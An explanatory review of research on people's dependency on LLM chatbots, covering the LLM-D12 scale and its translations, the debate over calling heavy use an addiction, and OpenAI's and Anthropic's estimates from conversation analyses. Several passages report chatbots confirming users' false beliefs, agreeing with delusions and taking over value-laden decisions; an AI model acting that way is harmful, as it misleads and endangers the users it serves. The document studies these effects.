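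These two results do not agree very well. HTMT estimates the correlation between the factors, but the squared correlation of 0.503 implies a higher correlation, of about 0.71. Even at 0.71, the factors share only about half their variation. A direct comparison also supports two factors. When the researchers forced all 12 statements onto a single factor, chi-square rose from 133.98 to 507.74, and by the conventional standard a rise of about 4 would have been enough to prefer two.

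The distinction is more convincing because the two scores also relate somewhat differently to things outside the questionnaire, such as the device people use. In the UK, people who mainly used an LLM on their phone scored 2.21 points higher on relationship dependency than people who used a computer, but no higher on instrumental dependency. Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in Spain, with a gap of 2.46 points. People in the UK who spoke to their model as well as typing scored 5.23 points higher on relationship dependency and 2.48 points higher on instrumental dependency, although the Spanish study found no clear effect of voice on either.

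The two forms are thus worth measuring separately, but they correlate at 0.6 or 0.7, so people who depend on a model for decisions often treat it as company too. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that each form may strengthen the other, as when someone who trusts a chatbot with work begins to confide in it. They questioned people only once, so they could not test this.

### People who agree with everything

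Some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Researchers include reverse-worded statements to detect this, since someone who agrees both that they need the chatbot and that they don't is probably not describing themselves accurately. Eight of the original 26 statements were reverse-worded. Seven statements failed the monotonicity check, all of them reverse-worded, so the only reverse-worded statement that remained was the one about using the model solely as a tool.

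A person who answers "strongly agree" to every statement in the LLM-D12 therefore scores 36 for instrumental dependency, the maximum, and 31 for relationship dependency. Answering "somewhat agree" throughout gives scores of 24 and 23, both above the UK average. The instrumental subscale has no reverse-worded statements, so it can't distinguish someone who tends to agree with statements from someone who is dependent. The survey's attention checks remove people who don't read the questions, but not those who read them and tend to agree. Their answers raise both scores together, which makes the two forms look more closely related than they are.

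Tran and colleagues give reasonable grounds for dropping reverse-worded statements, which take more effort to process and which people interpret inconsistently. But a general tendency to agree would produce the same failures, because it would lead people to agree with both a statement and its opposite. That tendency could also affect answers to the statements that remain. A simple remedy would be to write new, plainly worded statements that point the other way, such as "I am happy to make decisions on my own."

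The dropped statements also weaken the case that LLM dependency is something new. Yankouskaya and colleagues observe that many of them resembled symptoms of internet addiction, and take this as evidence that addiction models do not fit. One originally read "I spend more time on LLM than originally planned", which is a reasonable measure of loss of control. After the pilot they changed it to "I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding." It then failed along with six other reverse-worded statements, so the problem may have been the wording rather than the idea. The final scale still includes a statement about losing track of time, which works well and would suit almost any internet addiction questionnaire.

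In the UK and Spain, people who scored higher on a short internet addiction test also scored higher on both dependency subscales. In the UK, the link was stronger for instrumental dependency, which fits poorly with the idea that this form is mainly the deliberate use of a good tool.

### The scale in other languages

Translations offer a fairer test of the two factors because the statements were already fixed. Tran and colleagues tested a Spanish version, and Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) tested a Turkish one in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*.

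| Version | People in the confirmatory analysis | Statements | CFI | RMSEA | Alpha, instrumental | Alpha, relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (UK) | 263 | 12 | 0.958 | 0.076 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Spanish | 386 | 12 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 387 | 11 | 0.993 | 0.073 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The Spanish version fits worst. Its RMSEA is higher than the UK version's, although both models have 53 degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways in which the data could contradict the model. Tran and colleagues reply that RMSEA can be misleadingly high in models with few degrees of freedom, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. A likelier cause is that some statements work less well in Spanish. The statement about sharing one's private life had a loading of 0.573 in Spain, compared with 0.791 in the UK. Perhaps more people in Spain tell a chatbot private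 things without thinking of it as company.

Even so, the Spanish data separate the two forms more clearly than the UK data did on the test that the UK version only just passed. The squared correlation between the factors was 0.32, well below the average variance extracted for instrumental dependency (0.52) and relationship dependency (0.48). The HTMT was 0.65.

The Turkish version's apparently near-perfect fit cannot be compared fairly with the UK result. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues treated the six answers as ordered categories, whereas the UK analysis treated them as points on a continuous scale, and this choice can change the CFI considerably. They also dropped the last remaining reverse-worded statement. The probability of giving the most dependent answer to it should have been higher among more dependent respondents, but it was 0.30 among the least dependent fifth or so and only 0.09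 among the most dependent. Removing the statement raised the relationship subscale's alpha from 0.81 to 0.88 but left the Turkish version with no protection against people who agree with everything.

The two factors appear in other languages too. *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model* (Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026) found them among 402 German speakers. It also found that the scale works the same way for men and women, so researchers can compare the two groups' averages. *Measuring Large Language Models Dependency* (Alshakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026) validated an Arabic version. According to Tran and colleagues, the Arabic version had alphas of 0.85 and 0.90 and an HTMT of 0.64, close to the UK figures. The agreement across five languages is good evidence for the two-factor structure, but members of the original team took part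 in all the studies, so a test by independent researchers would add more.

Comparing countries is riskier than comparing men and women. The average answers to the questions on instrumental dependency add up to about 21 in the UK, 16 in Spain and 14 in Turkey. This doesn't show that British users are the most dependent, because the studies recruited people differently and a translated statement can be easier or harder to agree with than the original. Before comparing countries, researchers would have to show that people with the same level of dependency give the same answers in each language.

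### What a high score means

Yankouskaya and colleagues give no score at which dependency begins. To set one, researchers would need separate evidence of who has a problem, such as clinical interviews, and then find the score that best distinguishes those people from everyone else. The midpoint of the range, 21, can't be used instead, because it is roughly the average instrumental score in the UK sample and would label about half of those users dependent.

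The same score can also describe very different people. Only two of the six instrumental statements, those about lower confidence and unease, concern being without the model. A colleague of Dana's might strongly agree with the other four, because he loves the chatbot and uses it for everything, but strongly disagree with those two. He would score 4 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 26, the same as Dana, yet an outage wouldn't bother him. Only Dana shows signs of dependency, so a researcher trying to identify it should look at the answers to each statement.

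The relationship subscale has a bigger gap, because none of its statements is about how a person feels when the model is gone. It measures whether someone treats a chatbot as company and talks to other people less as a result. Two Replika users could therefore have had the same score the day before a change to the app, even if the change devastated one and hardly bothered the other.

A high instrumental score shows that someone habitually turns to a model for decisions, and usually that they feel less sure without it. It isn't evidence that they have lost control, or that their work or decisions have got worse. Yankouskaya and colleagues go too far when they define instrumental dependency as a form of "overreliance", because no statement on the scale covers whether the model's advice was any good.

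A high dependency score does not show that a person dislikes thinking. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues found no significant link between dependency and need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys mental effort. They suggest that people who enjoy thinking may also hand over tasks to get more done. However, their measure of need for cognition had low reliability (an alpha of 0.62), so the study could have missed a modest link. Liebherr and colleagues did find lower need for cognition among Germans with higher relationship dependency.

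Individual scores also vary from week to week. When 55 of the Turkish participants answered again after a week, their two sets of scores correlated at about 0.70, compared with 0.87 over the same interval for Goh's addiction-based scale. Given the spread of the Turkish answers, a one-week change of four points on the instrumental subscale would be ordinary. The scale is therefore better for comparing groups than for judging one person, and if Dana's score fell slightly after a month of using the chatbot less, that would be weak evidence that she had become less dependent.

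Tran and colleagues say that there is still little evidence linking LLM dependency to worse wellbeing, thinking or social life, and that it would be premature to call it inherently problematic. A scale with no questions about harm can't show whether dependency is harmful, so it would also be premature to call it harmless. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues advise anyone who wants to diagnose a disorder to add clinical criteria.

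## The view that the scales mistake heavy use for addiction

Some psychologists think clinical criteria should come before any scale. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers should not call heavy chatbot use an addiction until they have shown that it does the kind of damage addictions do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

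1. A behaviour is an addiction only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment.
2. Researchers have built at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction" on the model of substance use disorders, and people can score high on such scales without suffering that damage.
3. The rest of the research on problematic chatbot use doesn't supply robust evidence of the damage either.
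4. Researchers therefore have no good reason to call intensive or habitual use an addiction.

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues also worry that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. They compare the alarm about chatbots to earlier moral panics about new technologies that people adopted quickly. This history may explain why researchers looked for an addiction, but it is weak evidence that none exists, because people also worried about gambling, and gambling disorder is now a diagnosis.

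The paper's title says that people are not becoming addicted to chatbots, but if nobody has shown impairment, then nobody knows whether they are.

### How a hobby can look like an addiction

Many chatbot researchers use Mark Griffiths's six components of addiction. Griffiths holds that any behaviour with all six can count as an addiction. In *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?* (2013), he supports this view by citing questionnaires that researchers have developed for exercise, shopping, video gaming, work and social networking. His argument is close to circular if those researchers wrote the questionnaires to fit the six components.

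Suppose Dana's sister joins an amateur theatre company. In the two months before opening night, she runs her lines on the bus, rehearses longer every week, feels flat on her evenings off and cheers up once she is back on stage. Although she is enjoying herself, she shows salience, tolerance, withdrawal and mood change, which are four of the six components of addiction.

Griffiths could reply that the sister meets only four of the six components, because her use doesn't conflict with the rest of her life and she has never tried to stop and failed. He also defines salience strictly, as an activity becoming the most important one in a person's life. But most chatbot questionnaires are less strict. They turn each component into a fairly mild statement and add up the ratings, so strong agreement about preoccupation can make up for having no conflict.

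The DSM-5 list for gaming has a similar gap. A teenager could meet five of the nine criteria and still have his friends and his grades. He might think about a game all day, play for longer each month, get irritable without it, play to escape a bad mood and lie to his mother about the hours. The manual guards against classing him as disordered by also requiring significant impairment or distress. A total questionnaire score lacks this safeguard, even if a few of the statements concern impairment, because those statements count no more than the others.

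### Engagement and addiction

Researchers on computer use noticed this problem long before chatbots. In *Differentiating Computer-related Addictions And High Engagement*, Charlton and Danforth (2004) compared answers to two questionnaires, one about computing in general and one about an online role-playing game. In both, statements about euphoria, tolerance and constantly thinking about the activity seemed to indicate high engagement, meaning a lot of involvement without pathology. They called these the peripheral criteria, and took the core criteria, which include conflict, withdrawal and relapse, as better signs of addiction. Charlton and Danforth (2007) found support for the same division in a survey of 442 online gamers, reported in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*.

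The table applies their distinction to statements and topics from the chatbot scales, along with the earlier example of Dana missing a viewing.

| Statement or topic | Criterion | Suggests | A harmless reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more" | Tolerance | Engagement | The user keeps finding new uses for it |
| Persistent thoughts about AI | Preoccupation | Engagement | She is building something with it |
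| "Using AI to assist my studies makes me feel calm and relaxed" | Euphoria, loosely | Engagement | The essay is going well |
| "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence" | Withdrawal | Addiction | The essay is due tomorrow |
| "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" | Relapse | Addiction | Her employer expects her to use it |
| Missing a viewing because of a chat | Conflict | Addiction | Hard to think of one |

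The withdrawal statement shows that a distinction drawn from games doesn't transfer perfectly to chatbots, because nobody needs a game to finish an essay.

Factor analysis can show that preoccupation and conflict don't always go together, but it can't show that preoccupation is harmless. Researchers have to look at how people's lives are going to establish that. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, which examines five gaming disorder scales, describes a large body of work in which high engagement did not imply negative consequences, even for people who played dozens of hours a week.

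The largest test so far concerns social media. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (Maurage, Billieux and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed answers from 190,335 school students in 40 countries, whose average age was between 13 and 14. In most regions the answers fitted better when salience and tolerance formed one factor and the remaining statements formed another, the core factor. The salience and tolerance factor had almost no association with psychological problems, poor sleep or life satisfaction, while the core factor was weakly associated with them.

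A single factor already fitted well, and using two improved the fit only very slightly, raising the CFI from 0.978 to 0.981 and lowering the RMSEA from 0.038 to 0.036. The two factors' different associations with students' problems are better evidence for the distinction. But even the core statements were only weakly linked to those problems, so keeping only these statements may not be enough to fix the scales. Billieux co-wrote both this study and the critique of "ChatGPT addiction", so the two don't come from independent groups.

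However, some evidence suggests that engagement and addiction are hard to separate. Seah and Cairns (2008) surveyed video game players and found that the two were even harder to distinguish in gaming than in computing generally. In a follow-up diary study, how immersed players felt correlated at 0.763 with a combined engagement and addiction score, so the two measures shared about 58% of their variation. If this also holds for chatbots, the distinction should be hardest to make for people who spend hours in invented worlds, the largest group among the Reddit users who described themselves as addicted, and easier for someone like Dana, who mostly writes letters.

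### What the 37 studies measured

Dagnino and colleagues compared the definition in each of 37 chatbot studies with the statements that participants had rated, to check whether the researchers had measured what they intended to. The studies cover a narrow range of people, as 20 used college or university students and 17 came from China. A link between dependency and academic stress, for instance, may be due as much to demanding universities as to chatbots.

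The studies defined "problematic use" in three ways. Some defined it as addiction or compulsion. Others defined it as cognitive over-reliance, in which people let AI replace their own skills. A smaller group defined it as emotional dependence, such as treating a chatbot as a partner. The studies' measures often didn't match their definitions. Of the six studies that defined the problem as emotional dependence, four used addiction-type measures, and only one clearly measured an emotional bond. Of the seven that defined it as over-reliance and examined factors associated with it, only two clearly measured over-reliance.

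Long and colleagues (2025) defined AI dependence mainly as a behaviour in learning. The table lists six statements from their study, how Dagnino and colleagues classified each one, and invented ratings from 1 to 5 for three students.

| Statement | Kind | Can't stop | Is attached | Finds it handy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I often use ChatGPT involuntarily" | Loss of control | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | Loss of control | 5 | 2 | 2 |
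| "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" | Attachment | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" | Attachment | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| "My life is filled with conversations with ChatGPT" | Attachment | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | Preference | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **18** | **18** | **18** |

All three students score 18 out of 30, but one may be addicted, one treats the model as something like a friend, and one uses it instead of Google. If a researcher found that high scorers were lonelier, the whole effect could come from the students who were attached to the model, and the researcher would still report that loneliness is associated with "AI dependence".

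Dagnino and colleagues accept that others might classify the statements differently. An addiction researcher would probably count discomfort without ChatGPT as withdrawal and a life full of conversations as salience. They report 98% agreement between two reviewers on which abstracts to include, but no such figure for sorting the statements. This weakens the exact counts more than the main criticism, because a total score based on such statements is hard to interpret if researchers can't agree on what each one measures.

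The factor names in the LLMs Dependence Scale can also mislead. In the wider addiction literature, "functional dependence" means dependence that damages a person's functioning, but according to Dagnino and colleagues, the scale's factor of that name mostly measures trust in the model's answers. The damage comes under the other factor, "existential dependence", so a clinician who relied on the names alone would look for impairment under the wrong factor.

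Researchers also reuse scales for purposes their designers didn't have in mind. In 2024, Morales-García and colleagues published a scale of dependence on AI with five components: feeling vulnerable, worrying about one's relevance and performance, needing to keep an up-to-date image, seeking approval and fearing becoming obsolete. Most of this sounds like a worker's fear of being left behind. Later researchers nevertheless used the scale to measure dependence, which they variously defined as compulsive use, addiction and over-reliance. In one of these studies, they also compared dependence with anxiety about AI, but the two questionnaires overlapped, which produced part of the correlation.

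Dagnino and colleagues only partly agree with the sceptics. They found evidence of tolerance, withdrawal and compulsive use in several studies, and think the addiction criteria are relevant but incomplete. Unlike slot machines, chatbots can adapt to a user's mood and appear to understand them, so criteria based on gambling may miss someone who has come to prefer a chatbot to other people. A questionnaire based on those criteria could give a harmless enthusiast a higher score than someone who has stopped seeing friends.

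### Attachment in the strict sense

The word "attachment" raises the same problem as "addiction". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in which the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. Impram says the team wanted to find out what researchers had measured before accepting words such as "attachment" and "dependence".

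In attachment theory, which began with the bond between infants and their carers, a bond counts as attachment only if it meets four conditions. The person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort in distress (a safe haven), draws enough confidence from them to explore the world (a secure base), and is upset by separation. Greatly enjoying someone's company is not enough. Impram and Szabo's team concluded that the 12 studies showed meaningful connections but neither attachment in this sense nor a distinct behavioural addiction. They also rejected the idea that a single path leads from warm feelings to clinical disorder.

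One of the 12 was a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. That is some evidence of a safe haven. To look for a secure base, a researcher would have to test whether having Replika made the students more willing to, for example, join a club or speak in a seminar. Dana's evening talk about her sister also resembles a safe haven. Her restlessness during the outage would count as distress at separation only if she missed the chatbot's company.

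The review's original search records were lost, so the team rebuilt the list of studies and does not claim that it is complete. Some of the studies concerned robots or scripted chatbots and are weak evidence about LLMs. More importantly, the attachment test and the addiction test measure different things. A person could lose control over her use of a chatbot without feeling anything for it, or form a real attachment to one without being harmed.

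### The cost of waiting for proof

Shen and colleagues, replying to Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, agree that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as an illness, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms users. They have a point, because doctors who have no name for a problem seldom ask about it and have nowhere to record it, and the lack of records then looks like a lack of cases.

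Shen and colleagues' evidence answers only part of the objection. They found posts by searching Reddit for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so the posters' use of those words can't show that they were addicted. But a student whose schoolwork collapses because of a chatbot has been harmed, whether or not he calls it addiction. Shen and colleagues call such cases relatively rare.

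Psychiatrists have begun to describe more serious harm. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, cite clinical observations suggesting that intensive use may reinforce vulnerable people's false beliefs and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. They propose treating chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that interacts with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. The observations give doctors a reason to ask patients about chatbots, but they are weaker support for the addiction framework, because a chatbot that agrees with a delusion could do harm in a single night, even to someone who doesn't use it habitually.

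Doctors can also help people before anyone settles on a diagnosis. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that it is far too early to put chatbot disorders in the diagnostic manuals but not too early to act. Vasiliu likewise reviews problematic chatbot use without proposing it as an established diagnosis. The man with five virtual lovers got help with his sleep and work, and neither he nor his psychiatrist had to decide whether he was an addict.

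Using the existing scales to find such people would be a mistake, however, because serious problems are probably uncommon. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users have real impairment, and that a questionnaire flags 18 of them and 10% of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 people flagged, or about 16%, would have the problem. The other 98 would be enthusiasts, people with deadlines and people like Dana's sister. These figures are invented, but most of the people flagged will be healthy whenever a problem is rare and the test for it flags many healthy people.

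### What evidence would settle it

The simplest improvement would be to ask about impairment separately from use. *The frequency of impairments in everyday activities*, a Korean study of the internet, gaming and smartphones, did this by asking whether excessive use for leisure had impaired the person's daily activities in the past year. The researchers treated impairment up to once a month as mild and impairment once a week or more as moderate to severe. The Korean question left out work and study, but a version for chatbots would have to include them because many people use chatbots most for those purposes.

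A question like this still asks people to judge the cause of their own troubles. A student may blame the chatbot for bad grades that are due to depression, or may not notice when the chatbot is the cause. Stronger evidence would come from exam results, missed shifts, a partner's account, or an interview with a clinician who doesn't know the person's score. Dagnino and colleagues also want researchers to test scales against signs of impairment and to use chat records instead of relying on people's memory.

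Researchers would then need to follow people for about a year and compare those with similar hours of chatbot use and similar levels of depression at the start. If people with high scores on loss of control went on to lose more sleep, fail more courses or see less of their friends, the sceptics would have the evidence they say is missing. The case for addiction would be stronger still if people recovered after a trial assigned them to cut down. If high scorers did no worse than others who used chatbots just as much, it would be hard to argue that the scales measure an addiction.

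Gaming disorder is a precedent. The World Health Organization added it to ICD-11 after years of epidemiological, clinical and neurobiological research, and after growing numbers of gamers had sought treatment at clinics. Clinics could start counting people who seek help with their chatbot use now, without waiting for an agreed scale.

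## How common dependency is among users

Questionnaires can't yet show what share of users are dependent on a chatbot, because the LLM-D12 has no cut-off score and most studies recruited students or paid volunteers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, have both searched users' conversations with their chatbots for signs of dependency. Their estimates for marked signs are all below 0.3%, yet a third of young people in a large survey use AI as a companion. Much of this gap arises because the researchers counted different things.

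### Counting without reading the chats

Researchers first define what they are looking for, usually with examples. They give the definition and a conversation to a language model, which returns a label such as "yes", "no" or "unsure". The company can then count the labels without its staff reading the conversations. If Dana types "I can't choose between these two without you", the model has to classify the remark as sincere or exaggerated. To find out how often the model gets such cases wrong, researchers ask people to label some conversations too and compare the results.

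*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, checked its labelling model against a person's ratings of 50 conversations. The person rated each conversation on seven features, using a four-level scale from none to severe. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure overstates the agreement, because "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe". The test also included more severe cases than a random sample would, so it is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary conversations, which are nearly all of the total.

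### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) labelled over 3 million conversations for OpenAI and ran a four-week trial with MIT. One of their 25 labels, "potentially dependent", covers conversations that hint at dependence on the model for emotional validation or support. It doesn't cover practical dependence, such as being unable to write a report without ChatGPT.

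The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected more emotional use there. From late 2024, they listed the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day, kept adding new people this way, and followed everyone on the list. About 6,000 of these heavy users held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Most labels applied to almost none of the typical heavy user's conversations, often fewer than 1%. Among the top tenth of users the labels appeared regularly, and for a few people they applied to more than half of conversations.

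An average would not show this pattern. If 5% of conversations are emotional, every user may have an emotional conversation occasionally, or one user in twenty may have only emotional conversations. Only the second case would be a reason to worry about dependency.

These results don't give a rate for ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers chose people who talked to it a great deal. In a preliminary comparison of 398,707 conversations, most labels were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones.

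OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 40 million interactions, but this figure appears to be a count of labelling decisions rather than conversations. For the same study, Phang and colleagues describe about 36 million such decisions on just over 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation.

The researchers also received survey responses from 1,743 heavy voice users and 2,333 randomly chosen users. Only a minority in each group considered ChatGPT a friend or found talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face. Heavy users were slightly more likely to hold these views, and slightly more distressed when the model's voice or personality changed. Answering was voluntary, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started on phones, so the sample may have missed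 many of the people who talked to ChatGPT most.

The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations labelled as emotional. This is some evidence that the labels measure something real, but considering a chatbot a friend is not the same as being dependent on it.

### OpenAI's estimate for all users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a figure for ChatGPT users as a whole. The company looked for signs of "emotional reliance", such as an exclusive attachment to the model that harms a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to a news report that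 Sharma and colleagues cite, so the number of people would be:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

The true number could be much lower or higher. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary users, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.15%. The system may also miss people who are attached to ChatGPT but rarely mention it. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods develop.

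The figure also covers only one week. The share over a year would still be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, but 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if they were different people each week. The true share lies between the two, since some people have a lasting attachment and others may rely on a chatbot for a week after a breakup, which would count towards OpenAI's estimate without being a habit.

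### Dependency in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Their rating for "reliance and dependency" is broader than OpenAI's measure because it covers daily life as well as emotional support. The table gives the rating's levels, with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | Signs in the conversation | Share of conversations |
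|---|---|---|
| Mild | Habitual checking or discomfort without AI, but the person still functions normally | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without AI, distress when it is unavailable | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | Unable to function without AI | 1 in 2,500 |

The mild level includes discomfort without AI, so there is a good case for counting it as dependency. The three levels together make up about 0.9% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases alone make up 3,850 conversations, or 0.26%.

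In some of those 3,850 conversations, people asked whether to shower or eat first, checked every medical symptom, or kept repeating a question after promising to stop. Some people were anxious about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the cases, support from other people seemed to have collapsed, but most people still had some. The rating also included people who treated the AI as a spouse, so it mixes instrumental and relationship dependency, even though the researchers rated attachment separately.

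The rates depend heavily on which conversations are counted. Before rating any conversations, the researchers used a cheaper model to filter out those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Moderate or severe dependency appeared in about 3.5% of the 110,233 that remained. Software development accounts for roughly 40% of Claude conversations, so if programmers used Claude twice as much, the dependency rate across all conversations would fall even if nobody became less dependent.

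Sharma and colleagues also looked for three signs that a chatbot might be undermining someone's judgement: confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements for the person, and taking over decisions that depend on the person's values. Conversations with higher dependency ratings more often had at least one of these signs at a moderate or severe level. Among these conversations, higher dependency ratings also went with more evidence that the person had adopted a false belief or acted in a way they regretted.

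Part of this association is built into the definitions. A person who can't make basic decisions without AI fits the descriptions of both severe dependency and severe delegation of decisions. The same model also rated both features from the same conversation, so a single remark could raise both ratings.

Evidence of actual harm was rare. People appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. In some of the latter, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

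There is also weak evidence that these problems are growing. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate or severe warning signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, as did the group of risk factors that includes dependency. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether users had changed, had become more open about their troubles, or had started rating different kinds of conversation.

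### Messages, conversations and people

OpenAI's rate for users is five times its rate for messages because one message showing signs of dependency is enough to count the person who sent it. For example, if Dana sends 300 messages in a week and says in one of them that she feels lost without the chatbot, her rate is 1 in 300 by message and 1 in 1 by user.

The two OpenAI figures also give a rough estimate of the share of a flagged user's messages that show attachment. If 10,000 users each sent 100 messages a week, then at OpenAI's rates 15 of the users and 300 of the million messages would show signs of attachment. If all 300 messages came from those 15 people, each would have sent 20, or a fifth of their total. If those 15 wrote five times as much as everyone else, the share would be 4%. A user can therefore count as emotionally reliant even when most of their messages show no signs of attachment.

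The share of users affected is harder to estimate than the share of conversations. If 1,000 people had ten conversations each, Anthropic's rate of 0.26% would mean 26 conversations with moderate or severe dependency. Those could come from 26 different people (2.6% of users) or from as few as three (0.3%). Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and did not track people across conversations, so their study can't show how many users were affected.

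### Why surveys give much higher numbers

Surveys count people directly, but they usually measure use rather than dependency. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports on a survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which over a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion.

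| Whom or what researchers counted | What they looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% |
| ChatGPT users active in a week | Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| Claude conversations | Severe dependency | 0.04% |
| Claude conversations | Moderate or severe dependency | 0.26% |
| People aged 15 to 22 | Use of AI as a companion | 33% |

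The 33% figure is 220 times OpenAI's rate for users, but the two are compatible. Gallup's survey covered only young people and could include companions from any company. More importantly, a teenager who sometimes chats to an AI companion counts towards the 33% even if losing it wouldn't bother her. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium in quality than as high or low, and about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most of the 33% could therefore be using companions without depending on them.

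The survey still gives some reason for concern, because people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup could not tell what explained the link.

It also shows why results from one country may not apply elsewhere. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, 20% of young people used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English and, as OpenAI notes, left out users who said they were under 18. Their study therefore can't show how common emotional use is among Brazilian teenagers.

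### Dependency that leaves no trace in a chat

Dana was restless on the afternoon of the outage, but there is no chat record of it because she couldn't open the chatbot. Her other conversations would look much the same whether or not she could manage without it. A request like "Draft a letter about late rent" might come from someone who wants to save five minutes or from someone who no longer dares to write a letter herself.

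Company figures are therefore likely to miss much instrumental dependency. OpenAI's measures concern emotional attachment. Anthropic's rating covers everyday tasks, but only if the conversation passes the first filter and the person reveals that they struggle without AI. A programmer who panics whenever Claude is down, but asks it only about code, would probably not be counted.

Conversations are also poor evidence of functional impairment. An employee may never tell the chatbot that he has missed deadlines because of how much he uses it, while someone who types "I can't live without you" may be joking and have a good job and friends. People also use several products. If Dana wrote her letters with ChatGPT and discussed her sister with Claude, each company would see only part of her use. Adding the companies' figures wouldn't solve this, because it would count some people twice.

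### Companies studying their own products

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which signs count as dependency, which conversations to examine and which results to publish. Outside researchers can't check the published rates against the conversations they came from, and they rely on the companies to study dependency at all. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its project with MIT.

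The companies have an interest in reporting low numbers. OpenAI published its 0.15% estimate in an announcement that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by about 80%. This is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, and Anthropic has published unflattering results. Besides the rise in warning signs, it reported that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which Claude might be undermining their judgement.

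Both research teams included people from outside the companies and published their labelling instructions. Independent researchers could therefore ask a random sample of people to donate their conversations from every chatbot they use, apply the same labels to those conversations, and interview the donors about how they cope without a chatbot.

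## Whether frequent use leads to dependency

Frequent users tend to score higher on dependency, but their use may not be the cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also links high use to signs of emotional dependency, but it describes research on chatbots' psychological effects as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies. The direction of the link matters for someone like Dana, who opens her chatbot thirty or forty times a day. If heavy use causes dependency, she could protect herself by using the chatbot less, but if she uses it heavily because she is already unsure of herself, cutting down might only leave her unsure and without help.

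### How strong the link is

In the UK survey behind the LLM-D12, each extra point on the 0-to-10 frequency rating went with 1.36 more points of instrumental dependency. Yankouskaya and colleagues found half that difference, 0.68 points, for relationship dependency. The standard deviation of the frequency ratings was 1.38, so a person one standard deviation above the average would be expected to score higher on instrumental dependency by:

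1.38 × 1.36 ≈ 1.9 points

The same calculation gives 0.9 points for relationship dependency. Both subscales run from 6 to 36, and Dana would gain 2 points by changing two of her answers from "somewhat agree" to "agree". The standard deviation of instrumental scores, estimated from the spread of the answers, is about 6.4, so the 1.9-point difference in instrumental dependency is modest, at about 0.3 of a standard deviation.

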